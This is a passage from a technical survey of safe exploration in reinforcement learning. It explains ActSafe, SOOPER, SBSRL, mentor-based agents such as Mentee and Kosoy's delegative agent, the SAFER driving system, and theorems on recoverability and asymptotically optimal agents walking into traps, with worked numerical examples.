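As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian process models on a pendulum and on a cart that balances a pole. Each agent explored for ten episodes, and the researchers then used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or pole upright. On the pendulum, any rotation faster than a set speed counted as a cost, and the cost budget was zero. ActSafe incurred no cost on either task. A version that planned with the mean model and ignored its uncertainty exceeded the budget, and so did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety limit. Both versions of ActSafe used the same kind of mean model, so the difference came from the pessimism about cost. ActSafe's caution somewhat lowered its reward.

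For robots that learn from camera images, exact pessimism is out of reach. ActSafe then uses an ensemble of world models and replaces the worst-case cost with

predicted cost + λ · (ensemble disagreement).

This is MOPO's penalty applied to the cost instead of the reward, and as with MOPO, people choose λ by hand. An untrained network cannot predict danger, so the agents in these tests spent the first 200,000 of their 5 million steps collecting data without having to be safe.

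After this warm-up, ActSafe broke the limit far less often than the methods it was compared with on three simulated navigation tasks, and it earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On harder versions of these tasks, where the agent received little reward until it was near its goal, ActSafe substantially outperformed an agent that pursued only reward, and it exceeded the limit once. These results support pessimism about cost in large networks, but they are weaker than the results with Gaussian processes, which had no violations, and they exclude the warm-up.

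A further comparison showed that a limit can help exploration even without traps. In a simulated cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned a good policy after exploring for a million steps, while OPAX failed after a million and succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the limit confined ActSafe to a smaller region that contained the states with reward, whereas OPAX also spent time on states irrelevant to the task.

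### SOOPER: explore until the fallback policy has to take over

While ActSafe enlarges its safe set, it may earn very little reward, and someone must decide in advance how long this phase lasts. SOOPER, introduced in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), pursues reward from the first episode. It relies on a cautious fallback policy that meets the limit but usually performs poorly. The agent may depart from the fallback policy as long as that policy could still complete the episode within the budget.

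To check this, SOOPER keeps a running total of the cost in the current episode. Before each action, it computes

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the fallback policy.

If the sum is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. If the proposed action followed by the fallback policy would use at most 3 more, the total is 9 and the agent takes the action. If the agent has later used 7 and the estimate for its next action is 4, the total is 11 and the fallback policy takes over. That policy can still finish within the budget on average, because SOOPER checked this before allowing the previous action.

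The pessimistic cost is again a prediction plus a penalty for the model's uncertainty. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks and the agent can follow its own policy for longer. It can also enter states that the fallback policy would avoid, provided the fallback policy could then deal with them.

The exploring policy trains in simulation, where it may try anything. A simulated episode ends where the fallback policy would take over in reality, and the agent's final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 4 and a different route would earn 7 without triggering the switch, the agent learns to take the different route. If it finds nothing better, it takes the 4. Because the limit is built into where episodes end, the agent has no separate constraint to satisfy, and an ordinary algorithm such as MBPO can train it.

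A single objective covers reward, exploration and the enlargement of the safe set. At each simulated step, the agent receives

reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) · (model uncertainty).

The bonus leads the agent to places that might contain more reward and to places where data would reduce the pessimistic cost. Since the agent never stops pursuing reward, Wendl and colleagues could bound its regret over the whole of learning. They compare it with the best policy that meets the limit in the real environment, and prove that after N episodes its total regret is at most of the order of

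Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ is the maximum information gain from about N · log N steps. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the total regret and halve the average. Γ does grow, however, and the average falls to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. This holds for very smooth dynamics, for which Γ grows roughly like a power of log N, but it need not hold for rougher ones.

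The proof also relies on the strong assumption that, from every state, the fallback policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy. A policy that drives safely along its usual route but cannot recover from a skid would not qualify, since the agent may hand over control during one.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues gave SOOPER fallback policies trained with slightly wrong dynamics, then let it learn with the correct dynamics. It stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and on each task it roughly matched or outperformed every other method that stayed within the limit. The same was true on a camera-based version of the cart-pole task.

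SOOPER then controlled a real remote-controlled race car, updating its action 60 times per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyre obstacles, despite delays in its steering and in the cameras that tracked its position. Its fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Over five runs with different random seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and by the end the car earned about twice the reward of the fallback policy. This is some of the best evidence for the combined rule, because the car learned on real hardware, where it could not benefit from a simulator's errors. However, the test covered only one short task with a reset after each episode, and the car could survive a light collision.

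### SBSRL: a sample of models in place of the worst case

ActSafe and SOOPER both replace the search for the worst plausible model with a penalty, because the search is intractable. A large penalty makes the agent needlessly cautious, and a small one may miss real danger. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, offers an alternative, SBSRL, which draws a finite number M of complete models at random and requires the agent's policy to meet the limit with a margin in every one.

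This works if at least one of the sampled models is close to the truth. A policy that is safe in all the models is safe in that one too, and the margin covers the remaining difference. The agent does not need to know which model it is. If each sample has a probability q of being within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, the chance that at least one of them is that close reaches 1 − δ when

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − q).

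With δ = 0.05 and q = 0.1, 29 samples are enough. But a sample must be close in every dimension of the state, so q is the product of the probabilities for each dimension. If that probability is 0.1 in each of four dimensions, q is 0.0001 and the agent needs about 30,000 samples.

The margin also depends on ζ. It equals

ζ · √(number of state dimensions) · T² · C_max/σ_w.

For an episode of 100 steps with four state dimensions, C_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires ζ = 0.00001. The designer can accept a larger ζ, which makes the agent more cautious, or use more samples, which takes more computation. As data come in, SBSRL clips each sampled model to the range still consistent with the data, so the samples gradually converge.

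SBSRL also treats exploration as a requirement rather than a bonus. The agent maximises predicted reward while staying within the safety limit and encountering a minimum amount of model uncertainty along its path. It has to take a more informative route only when the most rewarding safe policy would visit too few uncertain places. When no safe policy can meet the minimum, the agent has learned what it can within its limits and stops exploring. The theorem then guarantees a nearly optimal policy among those the agent can reach by gradual safe changes. Like ActSafe's guarantee, it does not cover the fast run if the agent cannot reach it from the slow walk through such changes.

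With Gaussian processes and 30 samples, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode on the pendulum and the cart-pole, and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the mean model violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than ActSafe because it explored only when pursuing reward did not yield enough information. However, 30 samples are far fewer than the theorem normally requires. A variant that drew new samples after each episode also slightly violated the limit on the cart-pole.

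For larger problems, SBSRL uses an ensemble of five neural networks as its sample, and the theorem no longer applies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that this version stayed within the limit throughout training on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each. This version also drove a race car like SOOPER's for 75 episodes with three random seeds, after training on 25,000 recorded steps of a safe but mediocre policy. It earned more reward than that policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that averaged over the five networks had higher costs.

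The trial measured cost as the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres. As with ActSafe and SOOPER, the limit applies only to the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode can exceed it. That is acceptable for a small car among tyres, but not for a hazard that would destroy the agent.

### Looking before entering the corridor

Suppose the probability of a pit in the corridor is h = 0.1, and the designer allows a risk of at most 0.01. Entering the corridor carries ten times the allowed risk, so the agent may not do it, even though entering is worth 5.7 on average and the known route only 5.

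Now give the agent a weaker lamp than before. Using it still takes one step without reward and does no harm. It reveals 95 percent of pits and never raises a false alarm, but it does not distinguish a shortcut from a dead end. If the agent looks and sees no pit, the probability of one falls to

0.1 × 0.05/(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.0055.

This is below 0.01, so the agent may enter. If it does see a pit, it stays on the known route. The whole plan is worth

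0.9 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.005 × 0 + 0.095 × 5) ≈ 5.56.

A Bayesian agent would skip the lamp and walk in, for an average value of 5.7. The limit thus lowers the average value by about 0.14 and reduces the overall risk of a pit from 10 percent to 0.5 percent.

One look is enough for any h up to about 0.17. At h = 0.3, the risk after a clear look is still 0.021, so the agent has to look again. If the lamp's misses are independent, a second clear look lowers the risk to about 0.001, and the plan is worth about 5.2, compared with 5 for staying out. But if the lamp missed the pit because the pit lies around a bend, the second look will miss it too, and the calculated risk will be far too low.

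In the long row of corridors with h = 0.1, the agent looks into each corridor, enters if it sees no pit, and continues until it finds a shortcut or falls. It ends in a pit with probability 0.005/(0.3 + 0.005), or about 1.6 percent. That is much less than the 25 percent for an agent that does not look, but it exceeds the 1 percent limit that each entry met. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, a designer has to set the limit for the whole row or make the agent look twice.

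This argument depends on the agent having the lamp. SafeMDP can estimate whether a slope is safe from the ground beside it, but the agent can't learn whether the corridor is safe from anything on the known route. Without a harmless way to inspect the corridor, the agent stays outside at h = 0.1 and forgoes the same 0.7 as the pessimistic agent.

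## The case for learning about danger from others

An agent without a lamp can learn what is in the corridor only by walking in, and if there is a pit, it finds out too late to avoid it. But a caretaker may have already seen the pit, or another robot may have fallen in. The agent can use this knowledge by asking a mentor what to do or by training on records of other agents' failures.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from the fact that no learner can be sure of avoiding traps in an environment it knows nothing about. People have the missing knowledge for any task they can do themselves. Much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a prior or a safety limit, but a mentor can pass it on by acting.

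### Mentee: handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that never chooses exploratory actions itself. It usually plans like an ordinary Bayesian agent, but when exploring would be informative, it lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a trusted program. It doesn't need to be good at the task, but it has to avoid the dangers the designer is worried about.

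Mentee holds beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy. From these it computes G(m, k), the information that it expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. It then defers to the mentor with probability

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, η · G(m, k)/m),

where η is a constant and the sum runs over all lengths m and over k from 0 to m − 1. The weights add up to 1, and a length of one step has half of the total. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single mentored step therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the probability. The formula includes earlier values of G so that the probability stays up for several steps in a row. Otherwise Mentee might rarely follow the mentor long enough to reach something informative that is many steps away.

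Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring falls to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor. The probability falls because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring at a fixed rate, it would gain information without limit, which is impossible. Once the mentor has nothing more to teach, Mentee can predict accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, and it departs from that policy only when it expects to do better.

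The theorem compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current situation. As with E3 and R-MAX, an agent that has already fallen into a pit therefore meets the standard. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if its model generalises badly.

An approximate version of Mentee, an agent that can defer to a mentor, ran on a 10 by 10 grid. Some squares held dispensers that paid a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. Each square had a 20 percent chance of being a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves (posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explores with a probability based on information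 gain). Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7 percent of its steps.

The result shows that a mentor with no skill beyond avoiding traps can be enough. However, the comparison favored the agent with the mentor, because the other agents had no access to the mentor and were designed to try everything eventually. The comparison did not include a Bayesian planner without a mentor, which might have avoided the traps on its own.

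### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's agent uses the mentor's behaviour as evidence about which actions are safe. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the mentor would act in it. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, as in posterior sampling.
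2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it has not yet discarded. If the mentor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates, and the mentor acts in its place.
3. It updates its beliefs from the new state and, if it delegated, from the mentor's choice. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

Suppose the agent must choose between two doors, one of which leads to a trap. Under one hypothesis the mentor never takes the left door, and under the other it never takes the right. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates to the mentor. The mentor takes the right door, which rules out the second hypothesis. The agent learns that the trap is on the left without anyone entering it.

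This reasoning requires a mentor who never enters a trap and who, in every state, has a probability above some ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. The mentor can otherwise be mediocre. In an environment without traps, even a mentor who acts at random qualifies. Under these conditions, Kosoy proves that total regret is at most of the order of (1 − γ)^(−3/4), while the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the agent's horizon grows from 100 steps to 10,000. The bound on total regret grows about 32-fold, so the bound per step falls by about two thirds, and the number of delegations roughly triples.

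The delegative agent's regret is measured against the best policy for the environment, so the agent ends up close to optimal even if its mentor is not. This regret also includes the loss from every trap, with no resets. Mentee's theorem provides neither guarantee. But Mentee can consider every computable environment, whereas the delegative agent needs a finite number of states and hypotheses, and its regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, up to a logarithmic factor.

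### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

A robot in a real building never sees the same situation twice, so it cannot ask for help with each one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent apply advice about one situation to similar ones, without using a prior or a posterior.

The first version of the problem leaves out ordinary reward. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a in situation x avoids a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these payoffs and learns only by asking the mentor what they would do. Its objective is the product of the payoffs over T steps, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on every step. A low average risk is not enough, because small risks add up over many steps. The agent therefore aims to make the total gap between the mentor's chance of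 avoiding catastrophe and its own shrink to zero as T grows.

The central assumption is local generalisation. If the mentor's policy is π, then for any two situations x and x′

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

If x and x′ are close, advice given for x′ is almost as safe in x as the right advice for x. If L is 0.01 per metre, an agent that reuses advice from half a metre away adds at most 0.005 to its risk on that step.

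The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples, such as rules that brake whenever a distance falls below some threshold. Without a restriction of this kind, Plaut and colleagues prove, an agent that asks ever more rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy in the class and draws one at random in proportion to the weights. This policy proposes an action.
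2. The agent looks through its record of advice for the nearest situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If this situation is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
4. On a small random share of steps, the agent asks in any case and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

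The random questions limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would have done. The distance rule limits the damage from each departure to L times the threshold, because the mentor has approved the same action in a nearby state. A longer run needs a smaller threshold, which makes each departure less harmful but requires more questions.

When a situation is described by n dimensions, the gap in the chance of survival after T steps shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For one dimension and a million steps, these come to a gap of about 1 percent and about 100,000 questions.

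### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could satisfy this goal and still earn very little reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the agent also has to earn reward, has only one attempt, and may be unable to recover from a mistake. Its comparison between agent and mentor is much stricter than Mentee's. Each runs for T steps from the same starting state, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor's first action leads to a reward of 1 per step and the agent's leads to a pit, the agent's regret is T − 1.

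The algorithm is nearly the same, and most of the new work is in the proof. It splits regret into two parts. One part is what the agent loses because its actions are worse than the mentor's in the states it visits. The other is what it loses because it ends up in worse states. Local generalisation now applies to transition probabilities, so an action copied from a nearby state leads to almost the same next states as the mentor's own choice. If the total chance of being led astray during the run is R, the agent can lose at most about T · R, since no more than T units of reward are at stake. The algorithm keeps R to the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)), which gives

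regret of the order of T · T^(−1/(2n+2)) = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions grows at the same rate, so both grow more slowly than time. The agent gradually becomes self-sufficient while earning nearly as much reward per step as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an environment with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many states.

How gradually depends on n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound gives these figures:

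| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million steps | Length of run at which the share falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

The reason is that the number of questions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with n, like the number of observations needed to extend Dyna-SAuR's certain region. The SAFER driving system, described below, observes 101 numbers in one of its two simulators. The situations it encounters surely occupy only a small part of that space, but the theorem gives no usable figure for a problem of this size. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

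Local generalisation also depends on how the agent measures distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a distance based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike, and the agent would reuse the wrong advice without asking for help. The agent does not need to know L, but it must recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing detector can do.

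Kosoy's delegative agent avoids this difficulty, and the dependence on n, because it has finitely many states and can eventually learn about each one. It also eventually outperforms a mediocre mentor, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will match one.

### SAFER: training on failures that others make

All these agents ask for help while they act. *SAFER*, which Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed for self-driving cars, receives most of its help beforehand. Logs of competent driving contain few crashes, so a world model trained on them predicts the consequences of mistakes badly, which leaves it open to model exploitation. Correcting the model requires data about failure, which nobody can collect on public roads, so Qu and colleagues let other drivers fail in simulation.

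One dataset from the driving simulator CARLA combines driving by a competent expert with driving by 13 versions of a reinforcement learner, saved at different stages of its training, from nearly incompetent to fairly good. Random noise was added to the controls in some phases. The expert was also interrupted with scripted mistakes, such as keeping the throttle open when it should brake, but only where it could still stop in time afterwards. Each episode ran until the consequences were recorded. The data cover 22 million steps of a tenth of a second and include 30,566 collisions. The weak drivers caused 28,629 of these, about 17 times as many as the expert caused in the same amount of driving.

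The expert, itself a trained program, labelled every state with the action it would have taken and the value it assigned to that state. The world model learns from the recorded outcomes what each mistake leads to. The expert's actions show how to recover, including from positions that a good driver would never get into. The expert's values estimate how promising a state is for a competent driver, whereas the weak drivers' own returns would mostly reflect their later mistakes.

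A further network learns from the recorded crashes to predict the probability that a collision has happened by each of the next 16 steps. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so a network trained on such data could conclude that braking causes crashes. Qu and colleagues penalise it during training whenever harder braking raises the predicted risk. Ten times per second, the planner simulates 270 short action sequences and scores each by

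predicted return − 50 × (average predicted probability of collision).

A sequence with an average collision probability of 0.2 loses 10 points, and one that is certain to crash from the first step loses 50, which is roughly the total return of a good plan. Finally, the system drives in the simulator for a million steps and updates its predictions of dynamics, reward and risk. It doesn't change the values and recovery actions it learned from the expert, because the expert is no longer there to correct them.

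Qu and colleagues tested the system on 76 routes with three random seeds. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the score.

| Version | Driving score | Collisions with pedestrians per 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert without planning | 0.65 | 19.5 |
| Plans without the collision penalty | 0.62 | 20.6 |
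| Plans with the penalty | 0.70 | 12.7 |
| Also updated on its own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 |
| Retrained with more staged failures, many involving pedestrians | 0.80 | 5.5 |

Planning helped only once the penalty made the planner account for the recorded crashes. The last row is the most direct evidence for staged failures, because Qu and colleagues added data about the kind of accident their records covered least, and pedestrian collisions fell by more than a third. The overall score did not rise significantly with this addition, because the car also became more hesitant and got stuck more often. None of these versions learned from the expert's driving alone, so the table does not show how much the original staged failures contributed.

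The comparison with other methods is mixed. SAFER completed the largest share of its routes (95 percent) and earned the most reward per step. But DreamerV3, trained on the same data without the expert's labels, scored 0.82, which is not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80, and it hit far fewer pedestrians (1.1 per 100 km). It also did not have a million steps of its own driving to learn from. In CARLA, then, a good learner could get much of the benefit from the recorded failures themselves, without being told what the drivers should have done.

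The labels, or SAFER's planner, seem to matter more in MetaDrive, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. Across 100 test scenarios, SAFER earned an average reward of 53.4 per episode, compared with 46.3 for DreamerV3. When another car was steered into the agent's likely path, those averages fell to 49.0 and 39.4. SAFER had the highest reward in both settings, but it crashed in 18.6 percent of the normal scenarios and 31.4 percent of the dangerous ones. CurricuVLM, which trains on scenarios chosen to make the learner itself fail, crashed in 16.0 and 25.1 percent, so learning from other agents' failures did not fully replace learning from the agent's own.

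SAFER was also still limited by what its training covered. Updating on its own driving improved its score in the towns where it had trained, but not in two towns where it had never driven. In one test, the collision network gave early warning of nearly all the recorded crashes, but it predicted only about one in twenty of the crashes that SAFER itself went on to have. This is partly to be expected, because a working planner avoids the crashes it can predict, leaving only those it cannot.

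### A mentor at the corridor

Suppose the agent can ask a mentor who knows what the corridor contains and would enter only a shortcut. If asking takes no time, this is worth

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5,

whatever the probability h of a pit. That is 1.5 more than staying on the known route and, at h = 0.1, 0.8 more than walking in. If the question takes one step, the value falls to 5.85, the same as for a perfect lamp.

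Many mentors would instead avoid the corridor out of habit, without knowing what is inside. The three kinds of agent respond differently to such a mentor. The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe asks for help at the entrance, sees the mentor take the known route, and takes that route from then on. Its regret is zero because regret is measured against the mentor's performance, even if the corridor is a shortcut and both earn only half the reward they could.

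The delegative agent wrongly concludes that there is almost certainly no shortcut, because it assumes that the mentor would sometimes enter one. If it expects the mentor to do so in at least 10 percent of delegations, then 30 delegations without an entry lower its probability that a shortcut exists from 0.3 to below 0.02. The mentor has violated Kosoy's condition that it must sometimes take the best action, and the agent cannot detect this.

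Mentee may well go in, because it treats its beliefs about the mentor and its beliefs about the environment as independent, so it does not count the mentor's refusal to enter as evidence of a pit. Once it has learned the mentor's habits, it gains nothing more by deferring at the entrance, and it plans with its own estimate of h. At h = 0.1 it enters, with the same 10 percent chance of a pit as a Bayesian agent that never had a mentor.

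One could ask the mentor to veto dangerous actions instead. Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be better if the mentor could recognise every danger, since it would interfere less with what the agent does well, but they doubt that people can do so in complex environments. A person may never carry out some disastrous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not see the danger when an agent proposes it. Mentee avoids such sequences while exploring because the mentor chooses the actions, but nobody checks Mentee's actions when it follows its own plan.

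Asking for help also takes up other people's time. If Mentee acted once a second, deferring on 6.7 percent of its steps would take only about four minutes of the mentor's time per hour, but the mentor would have to stand by for the whole hour because the requests would come at unpredictable moments. Labelling states in advance avoids the waiting, but a person who labelled one per second would still need about 255 days without a break for SAFER's 22 million steps. Qu and colleagues could do it because their expert was a program that had already been trained over 11.8 million steps in the simulator. They suggest staging failures outside simulation on a proving ground with a safety driver.

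An agent can learn about corridors in general from records of failure. If 10 out of 100 robots that entered similar corridors fell into pits, the agent has a sound estimate of h. If the pits also had something visible in common, such as a broken handrail at the entrance, its model can learn to recognise the sign. If there is no such sign, the agent knows that h is about 0.1 and still has to decide whether to go in.

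## Can every mistake be undone?

Whether the agent should enter the corridor depends first on whether it could get out of a pit. Resets can justify trying the corridor even when a pit is likely, but without them the agent gets no more reward after a single fall. Most guarantees for learning agents assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, as the bound for UCRL2 does by requiring a finite diameter, or that someone resets it after each episode.

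### Heaven or Hell

The "Heaven or Hell" problem, as Plaut and colleagues call it, is the simplest case in which learning fails without such an assumption. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0. The agent can't observe anything beforehand that would tell them apart.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, takes this example from earlier work by Marcus Hutter and works out the regret. The example has two environments that differ only in which action is the good one. An agent that starts with the left action loses nothing in one environment and loses m over m steps in the other. Even if the agent chooses at random, going left with probability p, its expected regret is pm in one environment and (1 − p)m in the other. In at least one of them the expected regret is m/2 or more, so the average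 loss per step does not shrink as m grows.

Adding a safe third action would not make the environment learnable either. Suppose the agent can also stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that always stays is certain to avoid Hell, but its regret is m/2 in both environments, the same as the average for an agent that tosses a coin.

An agent therefore needs some further advantage, and Plaut and colleagues classify those researchers have given it. Some researchers tell the agent in advance which actions are catastrophic, or give it a policy known to be safe. A few let it ask a mentor. The most common approach is to assume the agent can make up for any error later.

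### What it takes for an error to be recoverable

Leike gives this assumption a precise form. Let V* be the best value the agent can still achieve from its current situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. An environment is recoverable if

largest difference over all policies π between the average V* after t steps of the best policy and the average V* after t steps of π → 0 as t → ∞.

An agent that has behaved as badly as possible for a long time and then switches to the best policy must lose almost nothing from then on.

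Recoverability requires more than being able to return to a good state. Suppose bad behaviour can always leave the agent 20 steps from a state that gives reward 1 per step, with no reward on the way. The agent's value is then γ²⁰ times what it would be in that state, a factor of 0.12 for γ = 0.9, 0.82 for γ = 0.99 and 0.98 for γ = 0.999. For any fixed γ this gap never shrinks, so the environment does not count as recoverable. Leike's remedy is an agent that looks further ahead as it gets older, so that a fixed delay matters less and less.

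Leike proves that if an agent in a recoverable environment eventually acts almost optimally from wherever it is, its average regret falls to zero. Posterior sampling meets this condition. When the horizon grows more slowly than time, every finite environment in which the agent can keep returning to the states that matter is recoverable.

Without recoverability, even a policy that maximises discounted reward can have regret that grows in proportion to time. For example, suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing forever, and another gives 0.5 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, their values are 6.5 and 5, so even an agent with complete knowledge of the environment chooses the first action. More exploration or a better model would not prevent this mistake, because it comes from the discount factor.

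### A standard that an agent in a pit can meet

Many theorists use a goal that does not require recoverability at all. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the difference

V*(history so far) − V(history so far)

falls to zero with probability 1, where V is the value of the agent's own policy. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this difference over time falls to zero.

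This standard compares the agent with the best policy, starting both from the agent's actual history. An agent stuck in a pit therefore meets it, because even the best policy would earn 0 from there. The agent also meets the standards of E3 and R-MAX for the same reason. Measured by regret from the start of the run, however, it has failed completely.

This standard is still hard to meet in general environments, where the rules may change after any number of steps. An agent that stops exploring can miss a change, but exploring too often loses reward. No deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments (those a computer program could simulate). *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that a randomised policy can. The paper's agent, Inq, explores with a probability that falls towards zero,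 but slowly enough that it never stops exploring. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t also never stops, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit.

Leike points out that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps and even requires it to explore them, because they might contain hidden treasure. He summarises the problem with a sentence he credits to Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

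### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this observation in "Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent." If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event, such as the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

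An event is called accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of k steps would cause the event with probability above some ε. It becomes inaccessible when the agent no longer keeps encountering any such situation.

The theorem also requires that no course of action in the real environment have a value approaching the maximum, which would mean receiving almost the highest possible reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this requirement the No Heaven assumption. An agent that found such a course of action could stop exploring, because nothing could be better. The environment may still give the highest reward occasionally.

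The main step of the proof is a "try everything" lemma. It shows that the agent must carry out every computable plan, of any length, infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. The argument is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent drives off a certain ledge n times and never does so again, although it keeps coming back to the ledge.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent has driven off the ledge n + 1 times, and then pays the highest reward forever. A program could simulate this environment too, so the agent has to do well in it.
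3. The agent never makes attempt n + 1. It therefore observes the same things in both environments and acts in the same way.
4. In the imagined environment, the best policy would drive off the ledge once more and reach the maximum value. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays clearly below that. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there.

If each attempt destroys the agent with probability ε or more, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this upper bound is 37 percent after 100 attempts and 0.7 percent after 500, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

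One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful all his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, because it can't leave a possibility like that untested.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which applies only when the dangerous opportunity takes up a lasting share of the agent's time. They add that the three best-known agents of these kinds (posterior sampling, BayesExp and Inq) try everything even where a heaven exists.

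### "Destroyed or incapacitated"

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem holds for any event, so it holds under every such definition.

They call the other outcome "incapacitated", meaning that the agent can no longer bring about its own destruction. They argue that this is a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world. A person can harm themselves with just a pen, as staff in psychiatric hospitals know, and taking away every means of self-harm leaves a person able to do very little. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

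This interpretation is more open to dispute than the proof. A robot that puts a gate across a stairwell can no longer fall down the stairs, but few people would call it incapacitated. The alarming interpretation holds only if an agent that closed off every way of being destroyed would no longer be useful. That is plausible for an agent that acts freely in the world, but much less so for a robot arm bolted to a bench behind a screen.

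### Which agents the theorem covers

The theorem gives no time bound. If the dangerous situation recurs once a year and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal, the machine will wear out long before the limiting result matters. An agent can also explore so rarely that its next attempt would come after the end of any realistic lifetime.

The proof also covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment. In its imagined environment, the rules depend on how many times the agent has driven off the ledge, and they change at attempt n + 1. An agent that assumes a finite MDP with recognisable states can rule this out, because in an MDP the same action in the same state always has the same outcome probabilities. If it accepts a small probability of error, as R-MAX does, it can stop after K attempts.

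Restricting the class in this way makes disaster less than certain, but it does not make the agent safe. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent (ε = 0.01), a learner that needs 10 attempts has about a 10 percent chance of destroying itself, and one that needs 100 has about a 63 percent chance. In Heaven or Hell, a finite MDP with three states, a single attempt can be disastrous. A restriction protects the agent only if it limits the danger, for example by requiring that every error be recoverable.

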